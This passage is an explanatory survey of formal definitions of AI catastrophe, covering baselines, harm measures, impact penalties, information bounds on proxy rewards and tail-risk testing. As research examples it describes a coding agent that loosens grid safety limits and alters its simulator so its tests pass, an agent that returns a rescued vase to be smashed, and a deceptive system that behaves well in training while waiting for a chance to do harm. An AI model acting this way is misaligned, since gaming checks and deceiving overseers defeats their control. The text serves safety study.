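The inequality applies to expected performance. With the gridworld's values, an agent that gets a return of 9 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1 would have an expected return of 8.1. This is above the baseline of 7.8, so the agent would not be η-catastrophic for any η, even though it would have a one in ten chance of ending at the orthogonal value of 0.

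At η = 0.5 the tolerance is much greater. An agent that returns 0 with probability 0.56 and 9 otherwise has an expected return of 3.96 and passes. An agent that always returns 3.8 fails, although its return is never close to 0.

A defender of expected utility would accept these results. In the model, returns represent the designer's preferences between gambles as well as between certain outcomes, so a designer whose returns give the gamble an expected value of 8.1 prefers it to going without the agent. Someone who finds a one in ten chance of ruin unacceptable must either assign ruin a return far below 0 or reject maximising expected value.

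The cut-off could also apply to individual futures, limiting the probability that the return is 3.9 or less. That probability is 0.1 for the first agent, 0.56 for the second and 1 for the third. The return can also be less than 3.9 without an agent, if the starting cell is far from S⁺, so a fair limit would cover only the increase in that probability that the agent causes. This version is an exceedance probability for lost value instead of deaths.

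Averaging over the design process raises a separate problem. The gamble between 9 and 0 might be about which agent training produces, with a 90% chance of a helpful one and a 10% chance of one that wrecks everything. An average of 8.1 may be a reason to start the project, but once the agent exists, the decision to release it should depend on that agent's test results.

### Which world without the agent?

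Calculating V∅ requires a forecast of what happens if nobody deploys the agent, which may depend on what other AI developers do. Suppose a rival company would release a similar agent a few months later, lowering the expected return from 7.8 to 2. The no-agent probabilities cover everything that happens in the environment, so on a literal reading they include the rival's agent. V∅ is then 2, and an agent that scores 2.5 counts as an improvement. Each company could truthfully report that its agent beats the baseline, even though the two agents together cause the disaster. Treating both agents as one would restore the baseline of 7.8, but the definition doesn't require this.

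If V∅ is below V⊥, the definition can classify an agent as catastrophic for improving the world too little. Marklund and colleagues describe a version of the gridworld in which the world starts near S⁻ and human activity tends to make things worse. If V∅ were −7.8, the threshold at η = 0.5 would be −3.9, so an agent that raised the expected return to −5 would count as 0.5-catastrophic. They restrict the definition to cases where V∅ is higher than V⊥ and call the opposite case contrived.

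The problem is probably contrived for the world as a whole, but a milder form is easier to imagine. A designer who thinks civilisation is likely to destroy itself even without AI will set V∅ only slightly above V⊥. If the gap is 0.1, an agent becomes 0.5-catastrophic by losing 0.05, whereas in the gridworld it would have to lose 3.9. The same η can therefore represent very different amounts of harm, and designers who are pessimistic about the future without AI will call smaller losses catastrophic.

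These values all come from the designer's preferences, so, as with Peterson's definition, what counts as a catastrophe depends on whose preferences are used. A company that cared only about its own revenue could calculate V, V∅ and V⊥ correctly and still approve an agent that ruined everyone else. Using the definition for public safety would require an r* that represents the preferences of the people affected, which the mathematics doesn't provide.

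### The definition of March 2026

Eight months earlier, Marklund and colleagues had used a different pair of reference values in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Contemporary value, V₀, is the best expected performance of a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. Their example is a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which would fall over and lie there, useless but doing no great harm.

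Primordial value, V̄, belongs to a very different agent. This one knows the environment perfectly and is extremely good at reaching its goal, but the goal contains no information about the environment or about what the designer wants. V̄ is the best expected result that any such goal can produce. If a superintelligent robot maximised the output of an untrained network applied to its camera images, it might rearrange the world into something that looked nothing like the present one. The safety threshold V† can lie anywhere in the range

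V̄ + σ̄/2 ≤ V† ≤ V₀,

where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward under that best goal. Performance below V† is catastrophic. Worst-case value is typically far below V̄.

Their practical example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. V₀ is the value of running the grid as people run it now. Random actions would do little damage, because getting a code change accepted takes some skill. A highly capable agent rewarded for few outages and for passing simulation tests is more dangerous. Most outages are protective shutdowns that start when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so the code still passes. These changes reduce the number of outages but raise the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

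Marklund and colleagues replaced this definition because it works only if an agent with an unrelated goal would do terrible things, and it is not obvious whether the agent would do so in a given environment. In the gridworld, an agent with the goal "Keep the state where it is" would score 4.1, even though that goal contains no information about where S⁺ lies, because people had already moved the state close to S⁺. If goals can refer to whole courses of events, as the March paper allows, V̄ would be at least 4.1 here, while V⊥ is 0.

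The new definition doesn't refer to any agent's behaviour, so deciding what counts as a catastrophe doesn't require predicting what a superintelligence would do. That seems a clear improvement, since the theory is supposed to explain how such an agent behaves. The drawback is that the definition assumes that short programs describe bad worlds.

The later paper also replaces the uninformed policy with the absence of any agent. It rejects the value of acting at random, a common reference point in reinforcement learning, because the effect of random actions varies too much between environments. Random actions would change almost nothing in Minecraft, but an AI opening and closing the valves of a chemical plant at random might kill people.

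### Harm below a default

Dalrymple and colleagues take their proposed definition of harm, including its default outcome, from *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022). Halpern is an author of both papers. In the formal version, each outcome o has a utility u(o) between 0 and 1, and the default is a utility d, the level that is normal or expected in the situation. An event causes harm if u(o) < d and the event, as opposed to some alternative, caused o instead of a better outcome o′.

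The default separates harming people from failing to benefit them. If a diner leaves no tip, the waiter is worse off than with a tip. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, d can reasonably be set at the utility of receiving one, so the diner has harmed the waiter. In a country where nobody expects a tip, d is lower and there is no harm, even though the causes and utilities are the same. Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage because it shows that the disagreement is about the choice of d, but it means that the definition can't settle the disagreement.

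Beckers and colleagues' definition of harm differs most from a comparison with the no-agent world when something else would have caused the same damage. In one example, a military drone bombs a refugee camp that it has mistaken for a rebel base. Rebels were about to attack the camp and would have killed everyone in it, so the deaths don't lower V below V∅. Beckers and colleagues still count the bombing as harm, because their test for causation lets an analyst hold some actual facts fixed, in this case that the rebels killed nobody, and then ask what would have happened without the bomb. The same reasoning would stop a company from excusing its agent's damage by arguing that a rival's agent would have caused it anyway.

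A self-driving car is a harder case. It detects a stationary vehicle that it will hit in eight seconds, but its system gives the driver ten seconds to take over. It steers into the safety fence, injuring the driver, Bob. Let the utility be 1 if Bob is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the vehicle. Compared with doing nothing, swerving raises his utility by 0.5. But if the default utility is 1, the car harms him, because he would have been unhurt without the swerve if we hold fixed that the car never hit the vehicle. Beckers and colleagues add a category of "strict harm", which excludes cases like this one, where the alternative would actually have been worse. Bob objects that the car should have alerted him and that he would then have avoided both obstacles. If he is right and the model includes that option, the harm is strict.

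The two conditions don't measure severity. A missing tip meets them and so does a massacre. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), by the same three authors, therefore sets the amount of harm, relative to an alternative outcome o′, at

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)),

and takes the largest value over the alternatives. For Bob, with d = 1, the harm is 0.5.

This measure can distinguish options that have the same expected value. Suppose half of the people with some disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% alive, so if survival is all that counts, V is the same for both and well above the baseline of 50%. Doctors nevertheless systematically prefer Treatment 1. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure harm against a default action, here leaving the patient untreated.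 By their measure, Treatment 1 harms nobody, while Treatment 2 harms the 10% of patients it kills who would have recovered untreated. Beckers and colleagues compare all three options and get 16% for Treatment 1 and 20% for Treatment 2.

One objection to measuring harm against a default action is that an agent that takes the default action can never cause harm. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare allergic reaction much worse than the illness. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor counts as having done no harm, which seems wrong. V∅ avoids this flaw because deploying an agent is never the default.

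For catastrophes, the harder step is extending the definition of harm from one person to a population. Beckers and colleagues warn against just adding up everyone's expected harm. Two policies might each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000, but most of us would judge them differently if one harmed people at random and the other harmed only members of a poor minority. Deciding whether harm occurred is also computationally intractable in general. Beckers and colleagues expect it to be feasible for their models only because those have few variables, and a model of how a general-purpose AI affects the world would have many more. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition just a starting point and expect it to be challenging to apply in a complex world model.

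### Inaction baselines and side effects

Research on side effects has used the no-agent world for longer and for another purpose. The aim there is to build agents that don't disrupt things unnecessarily, whatever their task. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the AI the utility function

U = u − μR,

where u rewards the task, R is a penalty for impact, and μ sets the penalty's weight. R compares the world in which the AI is on with the world in which nobody ever managed to turn it on. One version uses millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalises the AI if switching it on changes their probabilities. A powerful AI that took over the world would presumably disturb some of them.

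The comparison uses probabilities because small actions can have large effects that nobody could foresee. If an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits and this decides a very close election, its impact should still count as low. Marklund and colleagues' values also average over possible outcomes, so an effect equally likely to help or hurt cancels out.

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) showed that the choice of baseline can create bad incentives. In one of their test environments, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent takes the dish off the belt, because the customer eating the sushi would be an irreversible change. Using the world without the agent's actions as the baseline solves this problem but creates another in an environment where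 the agent is rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back to be smashed. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step and including the delayed effects.

V∅ gives the agent no reason to smash the rescued vase, because it measures how good the world is, and saving the vase makes the world better. An impact penalty measures only how different the world is, which is attractive because the designer doesn't have to specify which changes are bad.

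A penalty still has to reflect how large a change is. Krakovna and colleagues tested a simple measure, unreachability, that gives the maximum penalty whenever the agent can no longer return to the baseline state. Breaking one vase then receives the same penalty as breaking a hundred, so, as with a threshold, an agent that has broken one has no reason to avoid breaking the other 99. In an experiment where the agent had to push a box out of its way, every version of this penalty failed to stop the agent from trapping the box in a corner. The measure they prefer, relative reachability, averages how much harder it has become to reach each possible state, so breaking a hundred vases receives a larger penalty than breaking one.

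*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) penalises changes in the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals. Turner et al. found that even randomly generated goals, which contain no information about what the designer wants, made the agent behave cautiously while still doing its task.

### How much each method needs to know

The methods differ in how much they require people to know about the value of outcomes.

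| Method | Information about value |
|---|---|
| η-catastrophic performance | Three expected values on one numerical scale |
| Safety threshold V† | Expected values and a standard deviation |
| Default utility, harm or no harm | Which outcomes are better than which |
| Default utility, amount of harm | The size of the differences |
| Unreachability, relative reachability | None, until someone sets the penalty's weight |

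The weight in the last row reintroduces information about value, because choosing it means deciding how much disruption a task is worth. Krakovna and colleagues use one weight for all tasks, so it has to be small enough to let an agent break eggs for an omelette and large enough to stop it from breaking a vase while crossing a room. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that adjusts while the agent operates, which provides guarantees on the rate of violations, but someone still has to define a violation.

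The η rule applies its threshold only at the last step, although it looks like a threshold definition. The user does not have to choose units, because multiplying every reward by ten, or adding the same amount to each, changes all three values together and leaves the answer the same. However, the user still has to estimate the returns of extreme outcomes. Suppose an agent has a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster. If the disaster's return is −1,000, it lowers V by 1. If the return is −10,000, it lowers V by 10, which is more than the gap between V∅ and V⊥ in the gridworld. A limit on the probability of 50 or more deaths does not require that estimate.

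Nobody can currently calculate V∅ or V⊥ for the real world. Marklund and colleagues intend them for mathematical analysis, where a theorem about misaligned agents can use a threshold whose numerical value is unknown.

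## What can be proved from a threshold alone

Marklund and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind in March 2026, using their earlier safety threshold V†. It gives a lower bound on how much information about human preferences a designer must supply for a highly capable agent to perform at V† or above. The theorem doesn't require an estimate of how bad the outcomes below V† are.

### The price of staying above the threshold

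In the model, the designer's true reward r* gives every outcome a number between −1 and 1. An outcome is a whole course of events, and its reward doesn't depend on how it came about. Because r* is too complex to write down, the designer gives the agent a proxy reward r̂, which might be a formula or a neural network trained on people's choices between pairs of outcomes. The agent knows exactly how its environment works and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The agent's performance V̂ is the expected true reward of that policy.

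The mutual information between the two rewards, I(r*; r̂), measures how many bits of information r̂ provides about r*. If a designer sends the agent a fixed-length message, it must be at least that many bits long. The answer to a yes-or-no question supplies at most one bit.

The attainability of an outcome is the probability that a capable agent trying to produce it would succeed, averaged over the environments the agent might face. Let a be the highest attainability of any outcome. The theorem says that if V̂ ≥ V†, then

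I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/a) × KL(Bern(V†) ‖ Bern(V̄ + σ̄/2)).

Here V̄ and σ̄ are again the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when a highly capable agent pursues the best goal chosen without any information. Bern(x) stands for a coin that lands heads with probability x. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two such coins are:

KL(Bern(x) ‖ Bern(y)) = x log₂(x/y) + (1 − x) log₂((1 − x)/(1 − y)).

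It is zero when x and y are equal, and for a fixed x above 0 it grows without limit as y approaches 0.

With V† = 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.01, the divergence is about 2.33 bits. If the most attainable outcome has an attainability of one in a million, the designer has to supply at least 2.3 million bits. Other values give these minimums, in bits:

| V† | a = 1 | a = 1 in a million | a = 1 in a billion |
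|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 210,000 | 210 million |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 2.3 million | 2.3 billion |
| 0.9 | 5.5 | 5.5 million | 5.5 billion |

Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 multiplies the requirement by about 26, while attainability can change it by many powers of ten. People who disagree about where catastrophe begins could therefore still agree on roughly how hard it is to avoid, which is the main theoretical benefit of a threshold.

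A requirement of 2.3 million bits is only about 290 kilobytes, roughly the plain text of a short novel. Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is far larger. For their coding agent that runs an energy grid, an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might have to specify millions or billions of outcomes.

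That estimate seems hasty, because the divergence reflects how many bits it takes to find some good outcome, not to describe one completely. If one outcome in a thousand were good, finding one would take about ten bits, however long its full description was. The divergence would reach terabytes only if good outcomes were extremely rare. They may be, since hardly any random arrangement of a billion Minecraft blocks contains a city, but the theorem takes their rarity as an input and doesn't prove it.

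### The toy case

Marklund and colleagues explain the result with a toy problem, shown here with example numbers. There are infinitely many outcomes. Each is safe with probability 0.01, independently of the others, and has a true reward of 1 if safe and 0 if not. In any environment, only about one outcome in a million is attainable.

One way to generate such an environment is to give each outcome a random label from 1 to 1,000,000 and draw one label. Only outcomes with that label are attainable. The agent knows which label was drawn, but the designer had to choose the proxy reward without knowing it.

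The agent brings about the attainable outcome with the highest proxy reward. For each of the million labels, one outcome has the highest proxy reward, and V̂ is the expected share of these outcomes that are safe.

A favourite chosen without any information about r* is safe 1% of the time. Making it safe half the time takes at least 2.33 bits of information about r*. Rewards under different labels are independent, so what the designer reveals about the outcomes under one label doesn't help with those under another, and a million labels require at least 2.33 million bits in total.

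The designer can't save bits by making some labels certain to be safe and neglecting the rest. Making one label certain to be safe takes log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits. Doing this for half of the labels would take an average of 3.3 bits per label, more than the 2.33 bits needed to treat them all alike.

The toy problem also assumes that a policy picked at random leads to a safe outcome more than 1% of the time, say 90%, so the contemporary value V₀ is 0.9. This makes random behaviour safe and competent pursuit of the wrong goal dangerous, but V₀ isn't used to count the bits or to prove the general theorem.

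The theorem gives a minimum requirement for reaching any level of performance above V̄ + σ̄/2. Falling short of the threshold V† counts as a catastrophe only because the definition places V† at or below V₀. If V₀ were 0.6 and the threshold were 0.9, the same inequality would hold, but an agent that scored 0.8 would fall below the threshold while improving the world.

For the same reason, the theorem would hold with the threshold from the November definition, ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅, wherever that is higher than V̄ + σ̄/2. It isn't higher in the gridworld at η = 0.5, where the threshold is 3.9 and V̄ is at least 4.1. So even with the November definition, applying the March theorem requires an assumption about what an agent with an unrelated goal would achieve.

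### Why the worst case doesn't matter

The bound does not include the worst-case value. Rewards can be negative in the general theorem, so the proof replaces every negative reward with 0. The term σ̄/2 accounts for this replacement, which can raise the average from V̄ to at most V̄ + σ̄/2 if V̄ is not negative. This weakens the bound. For the toy problem, where V̄ = 0.01 and σ̄ is about 0.1, the general formula requires only 1.1 million bits instead of 2.3 million.

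If one outcome in a million changes from worthless (reward 0) to torture (reward −1), worst-case value falls from 0 to −1, because a capable and malicious agent would find one of these outcomes in any environment. But V̄ + σ̄/2 changes by only about two millionths, and the bound stays practically the same.

The counting argument also suggests why an agent with the wrong goal would be more likely to ruin things than to torture anyone. An objective that led to torture half the time would have to contain information about which outcomes are torture, and an agent that knows too little about human preferences to find the good outcomes also knows too little to find the very worst ones. If one outcome in a million is torture, the toy argument gives a minimum of about 9 million bits for such an objective, nearly four times what it takes to be safe half the time.

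### What the theorem assumes

The least realistic assumption is that rewards are independent, which would mean that learning a blackout in March is bad tells us nothing about whether a blackout in April is bad. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption in Theorem 2 by grouping outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same reward, and rewards in different cells are independent. The formula stays the same except that a becomes the highest attainability of any cell.

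They argue that a would still be tiny, but a is the highest attainability of any cell, so one easily reached cell is enough to make it large. A cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome if the environment involves no chance and the cell's outcomes are always either all attainable or all unattainable, but cells need not be like that. One counterexample is the cell of all futures in which the grid runs normally for a year. A capable agent could almost never produce one exact record in it, down to the last log entry, but it could probably land somewhere in the cell in most environments. With a = 0.5, the minimum in the example drops from 2.3 million bits to less than five.

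Both theorems also assume that the designer's preferences are unrelated to which outcomes are attainable. But people have already built hospitals and power stations, which makes a future with working hospitals easier to reach than an equally intricate but worthless one. Ignoring this advantage probably makes the task look harder than it is.

Much of the difficulty arises because the designer must also fix the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. If the agent in the toy problem could report which label came up before the designer answered, the designer would have to guide one choice instead of a million, and the minimum would fall to 2.33 bits. Marklund and colleagues recommend research on objectives that keep changing, where the designer reacts to what the agent does and the agent asks about outcomes it is unsure of. Such objectives would help only if people can judge the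 outcomes the agent describes.

Finally, the agent maximises the proxy perfectly. In Theorem 3 (Goldilocks' Law), Marklund and colleagues add a penalty for straying from the best uninformed policies. However few bits the designer can supply, there is a proxy within that limit that lets the agent do better than V₀ if the penalty is strong enough. The only condition is that some of those policies sometimes turn out better than others. The proof builds this proxy by adding random noise to a small multiple of the true reward, so it doesn't show that a typical proxy is useful.

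Developers often use a similar penalty to keep a language model close to the base model it was trained from. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that this can fail if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme errors are not very rare. Some policies then earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. The reward models they measured were consistent with light-tailed errors, for which they proved a much better result, but they warn that future reward models could differ.

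It is also unclear how far the March theorem covers existing systems. Marklund and colleagues say that it applies to any objective that modern AI development produces. They also point out that developers often stop training early and then freeze the system, and that the deployed system does not explicitly maximise such an objective. They leave to future work whether it might behave as if it did.

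### One wrong state

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross and colleagues study an agent whose values match people's almost perfectly. The function f gives the value of each state of the world to humans, and g gives its value to the agent. As the agent's optimising power grows, it shifts nearly all the probability to the states with the highest g.

They call g η-catastrophic if the expected human value in this limit is at most η for every set of starting probabilities and every way of concentrating probability on the states the agent prefers. Without a qualifier, "catastrophic" means that expected human value falls to the minimum of f.

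In the simplest version there are N states, values run from 0 to 1, and training guarantees that f and g differ in at most a fraction β of the states. Theorem 4.1 covers the case where f is not constant and no state has a perfect human value of 1. A catastrophic g can then pass the test exactly when

β ≥ 1/N.

If β is too small to allow a single error, g has to equal f. Otherwise, g can be 1 at the worst state and correct everywhere else, and a powerful enough agent will head for that state.

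Their example is an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach:

| Setting | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three of the four settings, so it passes any test with β ≥ 1/4, but it still crashes the trains. Twenty switches have more than a million settings, so ruling out such an agent would require an error rate below one in a million.

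The result changes if some states are perfect. Theorem 4.2 says that if f takes at least three different values and M states have a value of 1, a catastrophic g can pass exactly when

β ≥ (M + 1)/N.

To cause a catastrophe, the agent now has to undervalue every perfect state as well as overvalue the worst one. If people valued the setting with both trains going straight at 1.0 rather than 0.9, a catastrophic agent would have to be wrong about two settings instead of one.

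The definition is demanding. In that case, the original agent would give both the best setting and the crash a value of 1.0. One natural optimiser, starting from equal probabilities, would then crash the trains half the time. But another could always choose the best setting, so the agent's values would not be η-catastrophic for any η.

The result is worse for quantities that vary continuously, as most real quantities do. Cross and colleagues describe the world by a list of numbers between 0 and 1, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms. The test allows f and g to differ by more than some tolerance only with a small probability. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic g always exists, however small the tolerance and the probability (Theorem 5.1). They construct it by adding a spike to g at the worst state, narrow enough that g still passes the test.

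Researchers could check the worst state if they knew what it was. When there is only one, this check rules out every fully catastrophic g. It does not rule out an agent that drives human value down to 0.001, since η-catastrophic functions still exist for every η above 0. Such agents can be almost as dangerous as the ones the check excludes, so a proof that no "catastrophic" agent can pass would give little assurance of safety here.

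Partial and full catastrophe also differ when human value depends on several attributes. The earlier paper *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers agents whose goals omit some of these attributes. If such an agent's optimisation converges, it drives the omitted attributes to their minimum. The paper also defines catastrophe by a threshold, using the term "u-costly" for cases where utility ends up below a chosen level u.

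Cross and colleagues give the agent every attribute but let it trade them off differently than people do. Their example is a restaurant agent that cares about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. It might buy the cheapest ingredients and give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. If people value that result at 0.3, the agent is 0.3-catastrophic. It is not fully catastrophic, because serving fewer meals of the same quality would be worse, and an agent that wants more meals would never choose that. Full catastrophe requires a result that is better in at least one respect and worse in at least one other than each alternative. Cross and colleagues describe this as possible but not very natural.

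### Where the definition changes the conclusion

Marklund and colleagues define η as a share of the gap between baseline and orthogonal value, so a higher η means a worse catastrophe, whereas Cross and colleagues define it as a level of human value, so a lower η is worse. Suppose the world without the agent is worth 0.6 and orthogonal value is 0. A 0.5-catastrophe as Marklund and colleagues define it then has a threshold of 0.3, the same as a 0.3-catastrophe as Cross and colleagues define it. An agent that raises the world's value from 0.6 to 0.8 could be "0.9-catastrophic" under Cross and colleagues' definition, because that definition has no baseline.

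On this scale, with V† at 0.3 and a base model that also achieves 0.6, the definitions sort four levels of performance as follows:

| Definition | 0.6, no improvement | 0.5, slightly harmful | 0, ruin | −1, torture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below V† | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0.3-catastrophic (Cross and colleagues) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Catastrophic (Cross and colleagues) | No | No | No | Yes |
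| Catastrophic Goodhart, if proxy reward is very high | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The March theorem would not hold under the third definition. It shows that an agent with too little information performs below V†, but not how far below, and in the toy problem such an agent is unlikely to reach the worst outcomes. Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 hold under the second definition as well as the third, because an agent that reaches the worst state is also below every higher level. Corollary 6.1, which concerns full catastrophe with several attributes, depends on the strict definition, and a reader who saw only that result would underestimate the danger of ordinary bad trade-offs.

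The two papers also describe different failures, since the objective in the March paper contains too little information about what people want, while the one in the railway example contains nearly all of it but has a single error where an error does the most harm. The railway agent would easily meet the March theorem's information requirement, so meeting it is necessary for safety under the theorem's assumptions but not sufficient.

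The March theorem is also stronger, because it covers every proxy with too few bits, while Cross and colleagues prove only that at least one catastrophic function can pass the test. They expect the most natural functions that pass a strict test to be well aligned. To calculate how likely a catastrophic function is, they would need a probability for each function that training might produce. They consider giving simpler functions more weight, but simplicity depends on the programming language, a problem that orthogonal value also has.

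Both papers point to limiting optimisation as a remedy. Cross and colleagues suggest quantilisers, which choose from the top fraction of options instead of always taking the best. In a yard with 20 switches, where the agent is wrong only about one disastrous setting, picking at random from its top 1% of settings would cause the disaster about once in 10,000 choices instead of every time. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how bad the disaster would be.

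## Checking whether a system meets a threshold specification

The bit count in the March theorem does not require an estimate of how bad the outcomes below the threshold are. Supporters of thresholds can similarly claim that, when testing real systems, it is easier to check that a system stays on the right side of a threshold than to estimate how much harm it would do. This claim rests on three premises: that a system can satisfy a threshold specification completely, that testers can put an upper bound on how often an event happens without knowing how bad it would be, and that a computer can check for an event if the answer is yes or no.

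### A requirement that a system can meet in full

Dalrymple and colleagues ban scores with no upper limit in order to relieve "optimisation pressure". A system told to make some quantity as large as possible always has a reason to do more, which might include taking more resources or control. That reason disappears if the system can satisfy its specification completely.

Giving the score a maximum doesn't remove the pressure to keep reducing risk. Suppose a system's score is 1 − P(L ≥ 50), where L is again the number of deaths it causes in a year. The score can't exceed 1, but a system that has cut the probability of 50 or more deaths from one in a million to one in ten million can still raise its score by cutting it further, perhaps by putting everyone who might interfere with its safety measures under surveillance. A limit, P(L ≥ 50) ≤ δ, removes that pressure. If δ is one in a million,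 a system at one in ten million gains nothing by reducing the probability further.

A limit on expected loss works just as well, because a system can also fully meet E[L] ≤ 1. So the first premise is a good reason to prefer limits to maximisation, but not to prefer threshold definitions to magnitude definitions.

Setting a limit may not stop a system from maximising. If the system is unsure whether it has met the limit, it may try to maximise its certainty that it has. Dalrymple and colleagues' design reduces this problem by having a separate verifier do the check. The system's main task may also involve maximising. A trading system told to maximise profit while keeping P(L ≥ 50) below δ will still try to earn as much as it can, so it will tend to use up whatever risk the limit allows.

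### Three in a million

The second premise has a simple statistical basis. Suppose the event has the same unknown probability p in every trial, the trials are independent, and testers run n of them without seeing it. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After a million clean trials, the bound is 3 in a million. The calculation doesn't use the event's severity at all.

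Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening. They conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. A car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of covering a million miles without an intervention, so the record supports their conclusion with only 63% confidence. Reaching 95% confidence would take three million miles without an intervention.

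Showing that p is at most δ takes about 3/δ trials without a failure, which is impractical when δ is very small. For the aviation limit of one failure in a billion flight-hours, it would take 3 billion flight-hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

To bound the expected loss from the same clean record, testers also need a maximum loss, Lₘₐₓ:

E[L] ≤ (3/n) × Lₘₐₓ.

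After a million trials without an accident, the bound on accident frequency is 3 in a million, whatever the size of the worst possible accident. This is an advantage for thresholds, because the bound on expected deaths does depend on that size. If the worst accident kills 6 million people, the bound is 18 deaths per trial. If it kills all 8 billion people alive, the bound is 24,000 deaths per trial, which is useless. With no maximum there is no bound, because an accident that the trials happened to miss could be large enough to push the expected loss above any figure. Heavy-tailed losses cause similar trouble even when the record includes some accidents.

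Engineers can also easily combine yes-or-no events using fault trees, diagrams that show which combinations of component failures lead to an accident. If two redundant components each fail once in 1,000 uses, and fail independently, they fail together once in a million uses. Testers can then check each component with about 3,000 failure-free trials instead of checking the pair with 3 million. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest doing this with several AI models that screen for malicious inputs. Independence is a strong assumption there, because models trained on similar data may well miss the same inputs.

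Repeated trials can't test for catastrophes directly, because nobody will run a million trials in which 50 people might die. Testers of AI models instead check outputs, such as whether a model gives instructions for a weapon. Such an output is a reference event that comes earlier in the chain of causes, so a bound on its frequency limits only the deaths from that route.

### Yes or no, and by how much

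Verification tools often take specifications written in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. For example, probabilistic computation tree logic, which Dalrymple and colleagues mention, can express the requirement that the probability of ever reaching a state marked "catastrophe" is at most one in a million. This requirement depends on two cut-offs, one for which states are marked and one for the probability. A system either meets the requirement or doesn't, so a system with a two-in-a-million chance of catastrophe fails, as does one that is certain to cause it.

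Temporal logics for quantities such as speed and distance can also have a graded version. Suppose a robot must always stay at least 2 metres away from people. The graded score for a run is the smallest value that "distance minus 2" takes at any moment:

| Closest approach | Yes or no | Graded score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | Yes | 3 |
| 2.1 m | Yes | 0.1 |
| 1.9 m | No | −0.1 |
| 0 m (contact) | No | −2 |

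The sign of the score shows whether a run met the specification, and its size shows by what margin. The size helps testers find failures, because a search program can move from a run that scores 3 to one that scores 0.1, and then to one that scores below zero. With only yes-or-no answers, the program could not rank safe runs by how close they came to failing.

The graded score still doesn't measure harm. A robot scores −2 whether it touches someone at walking pace or hits them at full speed. A magnitude definition would need to include harm itself in the formula, for example as 50 − L, which requires an estimate of L. Specifications can combine threshold and magnitude conditions. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues describe a "rulebook" of prioritized rules, some of which are temporal-logic conditions and others cost functions.

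### The engineering assistant

The most developed attempt to use a yes-or-no catastrophe in testing AI is the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a research agenda from 2024. Its example is a powerful AI engineering assistant, M, that receives a project description x and suggests an action M(x). Its users want it never to suggest something like a doomsday device. A second program, the catastrophe detector C, outputs 1 if an action would cause large-scale harm and 0 otherwise. The quantity to estimate is

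P(C(M(x)) = 1),

where x comes from some chosen distribution of project descriptions. The agenda counts a behaviour as catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world. Destroying all life qualifies. A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is undesirable but does not.

In the example, it is practical for developers to use C during training but not on every output afterwards. In adversarial training, the usual method, a red team searches for inputs that trigger C, and developers then train M on them. If such inputs are rare enough, the team finds none and can't tell whether their true probability is zero or just very small.

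This matters most for a deceptive system, one that behaves well in training and waits for a chance to do harm. Such a system would occasionally mistake a test for a real chance. These mistakes might be far too rare for a red team to see, but they would make the system more likely to trigger C than a harmless one. A rough estimate of that probability might be enough to tell the two apart. Catastrophic actions are complicated, so the Alignment Research Center expects that a harmless system would almost never produce one by accident.

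The proposed method estimates such small probabilities by studying the network's internal workings. Suppose C reports a catastrophe only when an action is extreme in 20 respects at once, and each respect corresponds to one internal feature that is active 1% of the time. If the features are independent, the estimated probability is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which can be calculated without finding a catastrophic input.

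A more general version treats M and C as one network and tracks the probability distribution of the activations layer by layer. The simplest method approximates each layer's activations (the numbers it computes) with a normal distribution, then uses that to find the closest normal distribution for the next layer, until it reaches C's output. Another method models each layer's activations as a sum of independent features.

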